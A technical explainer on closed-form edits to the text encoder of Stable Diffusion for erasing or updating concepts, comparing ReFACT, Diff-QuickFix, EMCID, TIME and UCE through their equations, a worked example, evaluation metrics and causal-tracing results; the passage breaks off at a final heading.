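# Closed-form edits to the text encoder of text-to-image models

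## How a prompt reaches the image, and where it can be edited

Stable Diffusion, the openly available text-to-image model used in most research on this subject, uses two main networks to turn a written prompt into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). A denoiser then produces the image by removing noise step by step, using those vectors at each step. A closed-form edit to the text encoder changes what the model generates for a given phrase by solving an equation for new weights in one or a few of the encoder's layers. It needs no repeated training steps on the model and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged.

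People want such edits because models can imitate artists who object, and because the facts models learned in training become outdated, while retraining is expensive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the remedies into fine-tuning, closed-form edits, and interventions that leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs. Three of the closed-form methods work mainly on the text encoder. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) rewrites single facts. Diff-QuickFix, introduced in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), removes or updates concepts in under a second. EMCID, from 2024, can make more than a thousand edits at once.

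Anyone choosing between a text-encoder edit and a denoiser edit will want to know whether the text-encoder edit affects other prompts less, and whether it still works when someone reaches the concept without using its name. Both depend on how a prompt travels through the model.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4 passes a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" through a text encoder. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of text and image encoders that OpenAI trained to match captions with pictures. The makers of Stable Diffusion kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser, a U-Net (a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again). CompVis gives 123 million parameters for the text encoder and 860 million for the denoiser.

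CLIP first turns the prompt into tokens. It lowercases the text, splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, describes. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes how these tokens fill the 77 positions that Stable Diffusion always uses. For an eight-word prompt with one token per word, the start token takes position 0, the words take positions 1 to 8, the end-of-text token takes position 9, and padding fills the remaining 67.

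Each token begins as a vector from a lookup table, and the 77 vectors then pass through twelve blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In self-attention, the encoder computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the resulting scores into weights, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix, $W_{out}$. Only self-attention moves information between tokens. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, $W_{fc}$, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, $W_{proj}$. Each part adds its result to its input vector, so a block adjusts a token's vector rather than replacing it.

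After the twelfth block, CLIP uses only the vector at the end-of-text token to match a caption to a picture, while Stable Diffusion passes all 77 token vectors to the denoiser. A change that looks complete in the end-of-text vector may therefore be incomplete in the vectors the denoiser receives.

The denoiser reads the vectors through cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, take the queries from the unfinished image and the keys and values from the text. If $c_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, its key is $W_K c_i$ and its value is $W_V c_i$. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

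$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V,$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. Each patch of the image thus receives a weighted average of the token values, and the keys decide the weights. A patch of sky may draw heavily on the value for "Gogh" and pick up swirling brushstrokes from it. Version 1.4 has sixteen such layers, as Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report.

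The words "key" and "value" have another meaning in the editing literature. There, a key is the vector that enters any edited weight matrix, and a value is the vector that should come out.

The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, and it starts as random noise. At every step the denoiser predicts the noise and a scheduler removes some of it. The denoiser makes each prediction twice, once with the vectors of the prompt and once with those of an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the text more closely. An edit that disturbed the vectors of the empty prompt would therefore disturb every image. The code in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows that the encoder runs only once and the same text vectors enter the denoiser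 at each step. CompVis evaluated the model with 50 steps, so a single encoding of the prompt is used in 800 passes through cross-attention layers. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

### One-way attention

Self-attention in the CLIP text encoder is masked so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The CLIP paper gives the reason that this kept open the option of starting from a pre-trained language model, but the mask also has large consequences for editing.

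In the example prompt, the vectors for "a", "house", "in", "the", "style" and "of" are identical whether the next words are "Van Gogh" or "Claude Monet". The vector for "Van" doesn't identify the painter either, since the name could still be "Van Dyck". "Gogh", the last subject token, is the first whose vector can reflect the full name, and it can affect only the tokens after it. A change at "Gogh" therefore cannot alter "house" in this prompt, but it can in "a Van Gogh painting of a house", where "house" comes after the name.

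The mask blocks one route for side effects, but an edit can still cause them because a layer's new weights apply at every position, including "house". Whether the vector at "house" changes depends on how the edited matrix transforms that token's own input.

The end-of-text token can gather information from every token before it. Arad and colleagues call it the only token that can, so they compare an edited prompt with its target at that token. In Stable Diffusion, the padding tokens after it can also gather this information. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the encoder has no padding mask, which is normally used to keep padding from carrying meaning. In a short prompt, a painter's name can therefore affect dozens of vectors besides its own.

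### Erasing and updating

To erase a concept is to change the model so that prompts naming it no longer produce it: "a house in the style of Van Gogh" should still give a house, but nothing recognisable as Van Gogh's. To update a concept is to change what a phrase stands for. The stock example is "The President of the United States", for which Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump and which the 2023 papers changed to Joe Biden. (That edit has since gone out of date in its turn.)

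Closed-form edits use the same operation to update a fact and to erase a concept. The editor picks a source, the phrase to change, and a destination concept, then solves for weights that make the source produce roughly what the destination produced before. To update the president, the editor uses "Joe Biden" as the destination. Basu and colleagues use the same equation to erase "Van Gogh" by mapping it to "painting". Papers name these parts differently. ReFACT calls the phrase to change the "edit prompt" and uses "source" for the old answer, Donald Trump. *Empty SPACE* (2026) calls the destination a "guide" concept, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls it a "neutral anchor".

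"Erasure" therefore overstates the effect of the edit, which redirects a name. The model need not lose its ability to generate images in Van Gogh's style. When the edit is in the text encoder, it leaves the denoiser, which learned the style from pictures, unchanged.

### Two places for the edit

A closed-form edit requires a matrix that multiplies a vector, with no non-linear function in between. The pipeline has such matrices both before and after the point where the encoded text enters the image model.

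On the text side, the editable matrices are inside the encoder's blocks. ReFACT changes $W_{proj}$, the second MLP matrix, in one block. Diff-QuickFix changes $W_{out}$ in the encoder's first self-attention layer. On the denoiser's side, the editable matrices are $W_K$ and $W_V$ in each of the sixteen cross-attention layers. These also process only text, since the image enters only through the queries, so one solution holds for every denoising step.

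An edit's position in the pipeline affects what the equation controls. A text-side edit in an early block changes the vector at "Gogh" before later blocks copy it to the end-of-text token and the padding, so one small change can reach all of them. But the equation fixes only the output of the edited matrix, and the later blocks are non-linear, so it does not fix the vectors the denoiser receives. A denoiser-side edit sets the cross-attention keys and values directly, but by then the concept has spread over many token vectors, each of which can bring it into the image.

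ReFACT also edits a smaller share of the model's parameters, which Arad and colleagues put at 0.24%, compared with 1.95% for TIME, the method they compare it with. Size alone is a poor guide to side effects, since every prompt passes through even a small matrix near the start of the encoder.

TIME and another denoiser-side method, UCE, are the usual points of comparison. TIME, by Orgad and colleagues, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses", and solves for new $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all sixteen layers so that the source tokens produce nearly the same keys and values as the destination tokens. The edit takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Only a general penalty on changing the weights protects other prompts.

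*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) generalised TIME into UCE, which edits many concepts at once and adds an explicit list of concepts whose outputs should not change. UCE can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections, which is partly why *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes it as a baseline.

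### How researchers score an edit

Orgad and colleagues took three measures from work on editing language models and adapted them to images. Suppose the edit turns "a dog" into "a green dog".

- **Efficacy** is how often the edited prompt itself, "a dog", now gives a green dog.
- **Generalisation** is how often the edit also takes hold in related prompts that played no part in making it, such as "a puppy" or "a chihuahua". Some papers call it generality.
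- **Specificity** is how often prompts that should not change stay unchanged, such as "a cat" or "a wolf".

For each test prompt, Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images and used a CLIP model to classify each as closer to the old description or the new one. Over 104 edits, TIME reached 88.1% efficacy, 69.0% generalisation and 68.3% specificity. The unedited model scored 90.1% on specificity because CLIP classed about one in ten of its ordinary images as the altered version. The damage from editing is therefore the drop from 90.1% to 68.3%.

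To measure erasure, many papers report the share of images in which a classifier still detects the concept. Kim and Qi call this the erasure success rate, although by their formula a lower rate means better erasure.

Two further measures assess the model's general performance. CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it to grade captions, defining it as 2.5 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, with negative values set to zero. Editing papers mostly seem to report the plain cosine, sometimes multiplied by 100, so a good match typically scores about 0.3 or 30. After "Van Gogh" is erased, images from unrelated prompts should still score high against their full captions, but a high score against "Van Gogh" means the edit failed.

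FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, usually generated ones and real photographs. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. An image classifier called Inception turns every image into a vector of features, and FID measures the distance between the two clouds of vectors from their means $m, m_w$ and covariances $C, C_w$:

$$\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

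Lower is better. Researchers usually compute it on images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

FID detects a general collapse in image quality but misses narrower damage. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE, FID was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5, but it rose to 72.4 at 500 artists. TIME's FID was slightly better than the unedited model's, 12.1 against 12.7, even though specificity had fallen by more than twenty points. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that an edit left related concepts intact, and specificity on closely related prompts should count for more.

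The text encoder being edited comes from a CLIP model, and the same or a related CLIP model often scores the resulting images. If CLIP confuses two painters, the encoder and the scoring model can share that confusion, and an edit that exploits it will score higher than a person would rate it. Basu and colleagues use CLIP score both to locate the layer to edit and to confirm that the edit worked. Arad and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring with a separately trained model, LAION's ViT-G/14, but it is also a CLIP model.

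The choice of grader also affects the scores. Arad and colleagues re-tested TIME on its own dataset and measured a specificity of 76.0%, compared with the 68.3% reported in the TIME paper. For the unedited model on MS-COCO, the two papers report the same FID but CLIP scores of 26.5 and 31.2, most likely because they used different CLIP models. Comparisons within a paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across papers.

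Most of this evidence comes from one old model. The TIME and ReFACT experiments both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended when the model came out in August 2022. Newer systems differ in both the denoiser and the text encoder. Many use a transformer as the denoiser, and some process the prompt with several encoders. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), for example, added a second encoder.

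## The algebra of the edit and what it protects

A weight matrix $W$ works as a store of associations, since multiplying it by a key $k$ returns the value $Wk$. In the layer that Arad and colleagues edit, the key for "The President of the United States" is the matrix's input vector at the token "States", and the value encodes the president's identity. Changing the association requires a new matrix that maps the same key to a new value $v$.

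Many matrices do this, because one new association constrains the matrix along only one direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a key for $W_{proj}$ has 3,072 entries, which leaves the other 3,071 directions free. Keys overlap, so changing the output for one also changes it for others. The three text-side methods choose different matrices, and that choice determines which other prompts give worse results.

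### Three solutions

Let $W_0$ be the matrix before the edit, $W$ the matrix after it, and $\Delta = W - W_0$ the change.

**ReFACT** requires $Wk = v$ exactly. Among all the matrices that meet this condition, it takes the one that least changes the outputs for ordinary text. The editor first runs a large sample of text through the encoder and collects the keys $k_i$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. The total squared change over that sample is

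$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top), \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The matrix $C$ records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. (It is a covariance, except that nobody subtracts the mean.) Minimising this sum under the condition $\Delta k = v - W_0k$, with a vector $\mu$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives $\Delta C = \mu k^\top$ and so $\Delta = \mu (C^{-1}k)^\top$. The condition then determines $\mu$, and the result is

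$$W = W_0 + \frac{(v - W_0k)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The numerator is a column times a row, so the edit is rank-one. It moves the layer's output for every affected key along the same line, $v - W_0k$, and only the distance differs. If an edit from "Van Gogh" to "painting" damages "Monet", this layer's output for "Monet" has moved in the same direction as its output for "Van Gogh", but less far. Arad and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on editing language models and computed $C$ once, from Wikipedia text.

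**Diff-QuickFix** drops both the exact condition and the text sample. For $N$ pairs of keys and new values, Basu and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert Wk_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2.$$

The second term adds up the squared changes in all the matrix's entries, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much they cost. Statisticians call this a ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum (Wk_i - v_i)k_i^\top + \lambda(W - W_0) = 0$, and collecting the terms in $W$ gives

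$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive, and the editor needs no data beyond the pairs themselves.

**EMCID** puts ordinary keys and edited keys into one least-squares problem. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write $K_0$ and $V_0$ for the keys and values of ordinary text, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the keys of the concepts to edit and their new values. They minimise

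$$(1-\alpha)\lVert WK_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert WK_1 - V_1 \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, weighs the edits against the status quo. At the minimum,

$$W\left[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\right] = (1-\alpha)V_0K_0^\top + \alpha V_1K_1^\top.$$

Xiong and colleagues then assume that the old weights already fitted the ordinary pairs as well as any matrix could, so that $W_0K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. This is a mild assumption, because it holds automatically if $V_0$ means whatever the old matrix produced. Subtracting the old weights leaves

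$$W = W_0 + \alpha(V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^\top\left[(1-\alpha)K_0K_0^\top + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\right]^{-1}.$$

The product $K_0K_0^\top$ has the same role as ReFACT's $C$. Xiong and colleagues estimate it from image captions, which resemble prompts more closely than an encyclopaedia does. They average $kk^\top$ over the sample and multiply the result by a scale factor. They prefer to control the strength of an edit with $\alpha$, but changing the scale factor has the same mathematical effect. Doubling the scale factor at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the same matrix as leaving it alone and lowering $\alpha$ to one third. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that old and new associations count equally.

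Solving for many concepts together balances their edits against each other, but the matrix can map keys to arbitrary new values exactly only if the keys are linearly independent. This allows at most 3,072 keys for $W_{proj}$ and 768 for the $W_{out}$ matrix that Diff-QuickFix edits. Long before that limit, each new edit leaves fewer directions in which the matrix can change without affecting other concepts.

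### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the solutions differ. Let $W_0 = I$, so that the old matrix returns every key unchanged. The edit should map $k = (1, 0)$ to $v = (0, 1)$ while still mapping another key, $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, to itself. Here $k$ could stand for "Gogh" and $u$ for "Monet", a related name that appears often in ordinary text.

The required change at $k$ is $v - W_0k = (-1, 1)$, which has length 1.41. Take ReFACT's formula first with $C = I$, as if ordinary text used all directions equally. Then $C^{-1}k = (1, 0)$ and

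$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $k$ reaches its target, but the output for $u$ goes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$, a distance of 1.13.

Now suppose that ordinary text uses the direction of $u$ heavily and everything else a little:

$$C = uu^\top + 0.1I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}.$$

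Here $C^{-1}k$ is proportional to $(0.46, -0.48)$, and dividing it by its product with $k$ gives the row $(1, -1.04)$. This row times $u$ is only $0.8 - 0.63 = 0.17$. The output for $u$ therefore moves by $0.17 \times 1.41$, or about 0.25, while $k$ still maps exactly to $(0, 1)$.

The ridge formula at $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

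It moves $u$ by 0.57 but moves $k$ only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the edit moves $k$ 91% of the way and $u$ by 1.03.

The table adds EMCID's formula, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same $C$ in place of $K_0K_0^\top$. It also adds a key $r = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which is perpendicular to $u$ and represents something the text sample hardly contains.

| Edit | How far $k$ gets to its target | Movement of $u$ (common) | Movement of $r$ (rare) |
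|---|---|---|---|
| ReFACT's formula, $C = I$ | 100% | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| ReFACT's formula, $C = uu^\top + 0.1I$ | 100% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 50% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 91% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| EMCID's formula, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 81% | 0.20 | 1.64 |

### Covariance against ridge

For a single pair, one expression covers all three methods. The output for any key $x$ changes by

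$$\Delta x = (v - W_0k)\,\frac{k^\top M^{-1}x}{k^\top M^{-1}k + \rho}.$$

For the ridge edit, $M = I$ and $\rho = \lambda$. For ReFACT, $M = C$ and $\rho = 0$. For EMCID, $M = K_0K_0^\top$ and $\rho = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

The number $\rho$ scales down the wanted and unwanted parts of the edit equally. Raising $\lambda$ protects the bystander only by weakening the edit. In the example, $u$ moves 0.8 times as far as $k$ for every value of $\lambda$. Only changing $M$ can improve that ratio, which falls from 0.8 to 0.17 when the covariance replaces the identity.

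A plain ridge penalty protects all directions equally, including those that no prompt uses. A covariance penalty weights each change by how much it would alter the outputs for ordinary text, so the solution puts more of the change in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The resulting edit can be larger and still do less harm. In the example, the covariance edit has a Frobenius norm of 2.04, compared with 1.41 for the edit with $C = I$.

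The covariance edit protects common keys but lets rare ones move further. It moves the key $r$ by 2.03, more than twice as far as an edit with $C = I$ would. The same could happen to a minor painter whom Wikipedia seldom mentions, because $C$ protects an average over the sample and a rare name adds almost nothing to that average. Measuring FID on everyday captions would probably not reveal the damage.

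The covariance can also weaken wanted changes. Suppose a paraphrase of the edited phrase produces the key $(0.95, 0.31)$, close to $k$ but leaning towards $u$. It receives 95% of the push that $k$ receives when $C = I$, but only 63% with the covariance. Generalisation and specificity both depend on overlap with $k$, and the equation does not distinguish a paraphrase that should follow the edit from a neighbour that should not.

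An editor who knows which neighbours matter can protect them explicitly, as UCE does with its list of concepts to preserve. Adding the pair $(u, W_0u)$ to the sums in the ridge formula, with $\lambda = 0.1$, gives exactly the EMCID row of the table, where $k$ gets 81% of the way to its target and $u$ moves by 0.20. Basu and colleagues' equation would also allow such pairs, but all the pairs they describe map an old caption to a new one.

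An edit should always protect the start token's key. The start token can attend only to itself, so its key at a given layer is the same in every prompt, including the empty one. If that key overlaps with the edited key, the edit slightly changes every image. A text sample that includes start tokens contains this key once per passage and so protects it strongly, whereas the ridge penalty gives it no special weight.

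### What the equation leaves to a search

All three formulas take the new value $v$ as given, and finding it can be the harder part. Diff-QuickFix runs the encoder on the destination caption and uses the old matrix's output as $v$. The keys also come from ordinary runs of the encoder.

ReFACT and EMCID find $v$ by gradient descent. They keep the weights fixed, replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector, and adjust that vector until the later layers' output is close to what the destination produces. The closed-form step then writes the result into the matrix. For EMCID, the search takes most of the time. On one high-end consumer graphics card, Xiong and colleagues report up to 92 seconds of search for each concept, but only ten seconds to solve for the weights for 300 concepts. The searches for 300 concepts could take over seven hours if run one after another,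 though they can run in parallel.

"Closed-form" therefore describes only how these two methods change the weights, which is less of the work than the label suggests. The search has the advantage that it evaluates a value by its effect after the later layers have acted. Diff-QuickFix has no such check, so it depends on a value that suits the destination caption also working in the source prompt.

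The closed-form step doesn't reproduce the conditions of the search either. During the search, the trial vector replaces the output at one position and every other position keeps its old output, but the new matrix multiplies the keys at all 77 positions. ReFACT and EMCID also compute $k$ as an average over several prompts, so the key in any particular prompt differs somewhat from $k$ and produces a value somewhat different from $v$, even in ReFACT, whose solution maps $k$ exactly to $v$.

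### From one layer to the image

In the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", "Gogh" is in position 8. If an edit to an early block changes the value there, that change can alter 69 of the 77 vectors by the last block, the one at "Gogh" and the 68 after it. The edit can change the eight earlier vectors only through their own keys.

Later layers don't pass the change on in proportion. In the worked example, suppose a unit in a later layer responds only when the second entry of its input exceeds 0.7. Before the edit, $u$ gives 0.60 and the unit stays off. The covariance edit moves $u$ by only 0.25, but it raises the entry to 0.77 and turns the unit on. A unit with a threshold of 1.5 would stay off even after the edit with $C = I$, which moves $u$ by 1.13. The distance a bystander moves in the edited layer is therefore a poor predictor of how different its picture will look.

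The altered vectors then enter all sixteen cross-attention layers, where even an unchanged token can gain or lose influence. The softmax makes the attention weights for each image patch add up to one, so if the edited "Gogh" receives less weight, the total weight on "house" and the other tokens rises by the same amount. This shift happens at every denoising step and affects the input to the next, but the text-side equations have no term for either effect.

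The searches in ReFACT and EMCID compensate for part of this gap. ReFACT compares representations only at the end-of-text token, which leaves the other 76 vectors unconstrained. Xiong and colleagues point out that matching text representations doesn't guarantee the right picture, so EMCID adds a second objective that compares the denoiser's noise predictions for the two prompts. But in their test, the text objective alone did nearly as well as the two combined, so the gap may often be small in practice.

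EMCID does not edit the last block because a change there at the last subject token could not affect its text objective. The objective measures the end-of-text vector, but the search changes the output at the last subject token, and no self-attention layer follows the last block's MLP to carry the change from one token to the other. An edit there could still alter the vector at "Gogh" that the denoiser receives.

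EMCID spreads its edits over several blocks, working from shallow to deep. The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that reach later blocks, so a key recorded at a later block before the edit would no longer match the one that block receives.

### The same algebra in cross-attention

Denoiser-side methods use equations from the same family but apply them to token vectors the text encoder has already produced. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes how UCE sets the target for a source vector $c$ to $W_0c^*$, where $c^*$ is the destination vector. UCE therefore doesn't need to search for a target. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the general form using three sets of vectors: those to erase, the anchors that replace them, and those to retain.

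An edit to the cross-attention key and value projections acts on the text encoder's output, so no later text layer can alter its result. If the solution maps the vector at "Gogh" to the key and value of "painting", each cross-attention layer uses exactly those, and the change can't spread to the vectors for other tokens. Edits inside the encoder have no guarantee this strong.

It is also narrower, because many vectors carry traces of the name by this stage, and each needs its own mapping or enough overlap with a vector that has one. The vector at "Gogh" also varies with the words before it, so a solution for one prompt fits another only approximately. The edit has to solve for 32 matrices, but the matrix to invert depends only on the text vectors, so the same inverse can be used for all 32.

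Even a perfect solution for $W_K$ and $W_V$ doesn't determine the image, because the softmax and the rest of the denoiser come after them. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to get closer to what the image model uses. It works out what to forget and what to retain using activations collected from each cross-attention layer during denoising, rather than text vectors alone.

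The algebra does not make edits to either the text encoder or cross-attention inherently less disruptive to other prompts. An editor could use a covariance in cross-attention or a plain ridge penalty in the encoder. ReFACT edits the encoder and protects the keys of ordinary text, while TIME edits cross-attention with only a general penalty, so a difference in specificity could come from the protection rather than the location of the edit. EMCID and UCE are a somewhat fairer comparison because both explicitly protect other concepts, but EMCID protects a broad sample of captions and UCE a chosen list. A clean test of location would use the same kind of protection in both places.

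### An edit outside the generator's path

In one extreme case a closed-form edit can satisfy its equation perfectly and have no effect on any image. CLIP has a final linear layer, the projection, that carries its text and image vectors into a shared space for comparison. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, remove classes from CLIP at this point. They collect the text vectors of the classes to forget in a matrix $T_f$ and those to retain in $T_r$, and minimise

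$$\lVert W - I \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert WT_f \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert WT_r - T_r \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is now a number that weighs retention. The solution,

$$W = (I + \mu T_rT_r^\top)(I + \lambda T_fT_f^\top + \mu T_rT_r^\top)^{-1},$$

is a ridge edit with a list of concepts to keep and zero as the destination for the rest.

The edit works as a way to change CLIP's classifications. Mishra and colleagues apply $W$ to the features of an image, and CLIP then assigns the class whose text vector is closest. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, they removed 40% of the classes. Accuracy on those classes fell from 83.8% to zero, while accuracy on the others fell only from 95.1% to 94.4%. On photographs of dog breeds, which resemble each other more, forgetting was just as complete, but accuracy on the retained breeds fell from 60.2% to 50.3%. None of these tests involved generating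 an image.

Editing CLIP's text projection would not change the images Stable Diffusion 1.x generates, because its denoiser uses the 77 token vectors from before the projection, which CompVis calls the encoder's "non-pooled output". Hugging Face's CLIP documentation describes a basic text model without a projection and a separate version that applies one to the pooled output, the end-of-text vector. If "Van Gogh" were erased in the projection, the model would still produce the same image from the same prompt and starting noise. However, a CLIP score computed with the edited projection could fall, making the erasure look successful.

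SDXL needs a separate check because its denoiser uses different outputs. Its second encoder has a projection, as Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows, and Podell and colleagues feed that encoder's pooled vector to the denoiser alongside the token vectors. An edit to this projection would therefore have some effect, but the token vectors from both encoders would still carry the concept through cross-attention. SDXL also takes its token vectors from the penultimate layer of each encoder, so an edit confined to the last block of the first encoder would have no effect, although it could change images in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

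## Tracing experiments: where the encoder holds a concept

The equations in ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix and EMCID work on many matrices, so an editor has to choose which to edit. Papers number the encoder's self-attention layers and its MLPs from 0 to 11. Diff-QuickFix edits attention layer 0, ReFACT edits one MLP in the upper half of the encoder, and EMCID edits up to eleven MLPs.

Basu et al. chose where to edit by causal tracing, a technique for finding which internal states carry a concept. Arad et al. and Xiong et al. instead edited different layers and kept those that scored best. The two approaches identified different parts of the encoder.

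### Three runs of one prompt

Researchers adapted causal tracing from language models to image models. Basu and colleagues run the same prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", three times.

1. In the clean run, the model draws the prompt as usual, and the researchers record the output of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van" and "Gogh" before these enter the encoder's first block. The picture should now lack the style.
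3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one layer's output at one token with the recording from the clean run. The remaining layers work from this mixture of clean and noisy vectors.

If restoring that one state brings the style back, Basu and colleagues call it a causal state. They repeat the third run, restoring a different layer each time. In the U-Net, which they divide into 70 layers, they restore the chosen layer at every denoising step.

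They measure the effect of restoring a layer as

$$\left|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|,$$

where $c$ is the caption and $x$ the image. The corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so in practice they compare layers by the first term alone.

Basu and colleagues used human ratings to set the minimum CLIP score that counts as a recovery. For ten prompts per attribute, people judged whether each restored image was faithful to its caption. The researchers kept the states that passed for all ten prompts, averaged each state's CLIP scores, and took the lowest average as the threshold. The threshold turns a graded result into a yes or no, so a layer that restores half of a style can count the same as one that restores none of it.

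They then applied the thresholds to larger sets of captions built from templates:

- 168 captions for objects (24 objects in 7 locations, such as "a photo of a vase in a room")
- 560 for style (80 objects in 7 styles)
- 560 for colour (80 objects in 7 colours)
- 56 for actions (14 animals doing 4 things)

The tracing experiments left out viewpoint and number because the unedited model often got these wrong. None of the captions depends on a fact such as who holds an office, the kind of association ReFACT mainly edits.

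### One state in the encoder, many in the denoiser

For all four attributes, the only state in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that passed the threshold was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. Restoring the fifth or sixth attention layer at that token did not bring the concept back.

In the U-Net, by contrast, causal states were scattered, more densely in the second half, and varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Restoring some states worked even without the caption in later layers. When Basu and colleagues replaced the whole encoded caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after a certain residual block, restoring that block still brought back the object.

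So the encoder result concerns how a name reaches the denoiser, which still holds the style itself.

The first attention layer may matter partly because it is the first place where information from "Van" can reach the vector at "Gogh", and every later layer builds on the result. But the finding also holds for one-word subjects such as "dog", which have no other words to combine with, so there must be some other reason too.

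The method itself probably favours early layers. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, so restoring a late layer corrects one term in a sum that otherwise comes from noise, while restoring the first layer also improves the input to every later layer. Researchers who trace language models often restore several layers together. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, restore five neighbouring layers by default. Basu and colleagues restored one at a time, so they might have missed a concept spread over several encoder layers.

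Newer evidence does support the importance of the first layer. *TIE* (2026) removes information, whereas causal tracing restores it. It masks an attribute word in one attention layer at a time, so that no token can attend to the word in that layer. Masking the word in the first layer often removes or weakens the attribute in the picture, while masking it in later layers has a much smaller effect. The first-layer result is stronger than it may seem, because tokens can still attend to the word in all the later layers.

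Other kinds of meaning, such as negation, involve more of the encoder's layers. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) applies causal tracing to captions with a negation. The effect is concentrated at a few token positions in layers 0 to 3 (layer 0 is the starting vectors), spreads out in the middle layers, and concentrates again in layers 9 to 12. The finding of a single early state therefore applies to objects, styles, colours and actions in short captions, and shouldn't be taken as a general fact about CLIP.

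Basu and colleagues also checked their result by applying the Diff-QuickFix equation to each of the other attention layers, 1 to 11, to remove styles and objects and to update facts. The images stayed close to those of the unedited model, and their CLIP scores against the old concept stayed high. Only the edit to layer 0 worked, and they concluded that finding the causal state is particularly important for a targeted edit.

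### Models with other encoders

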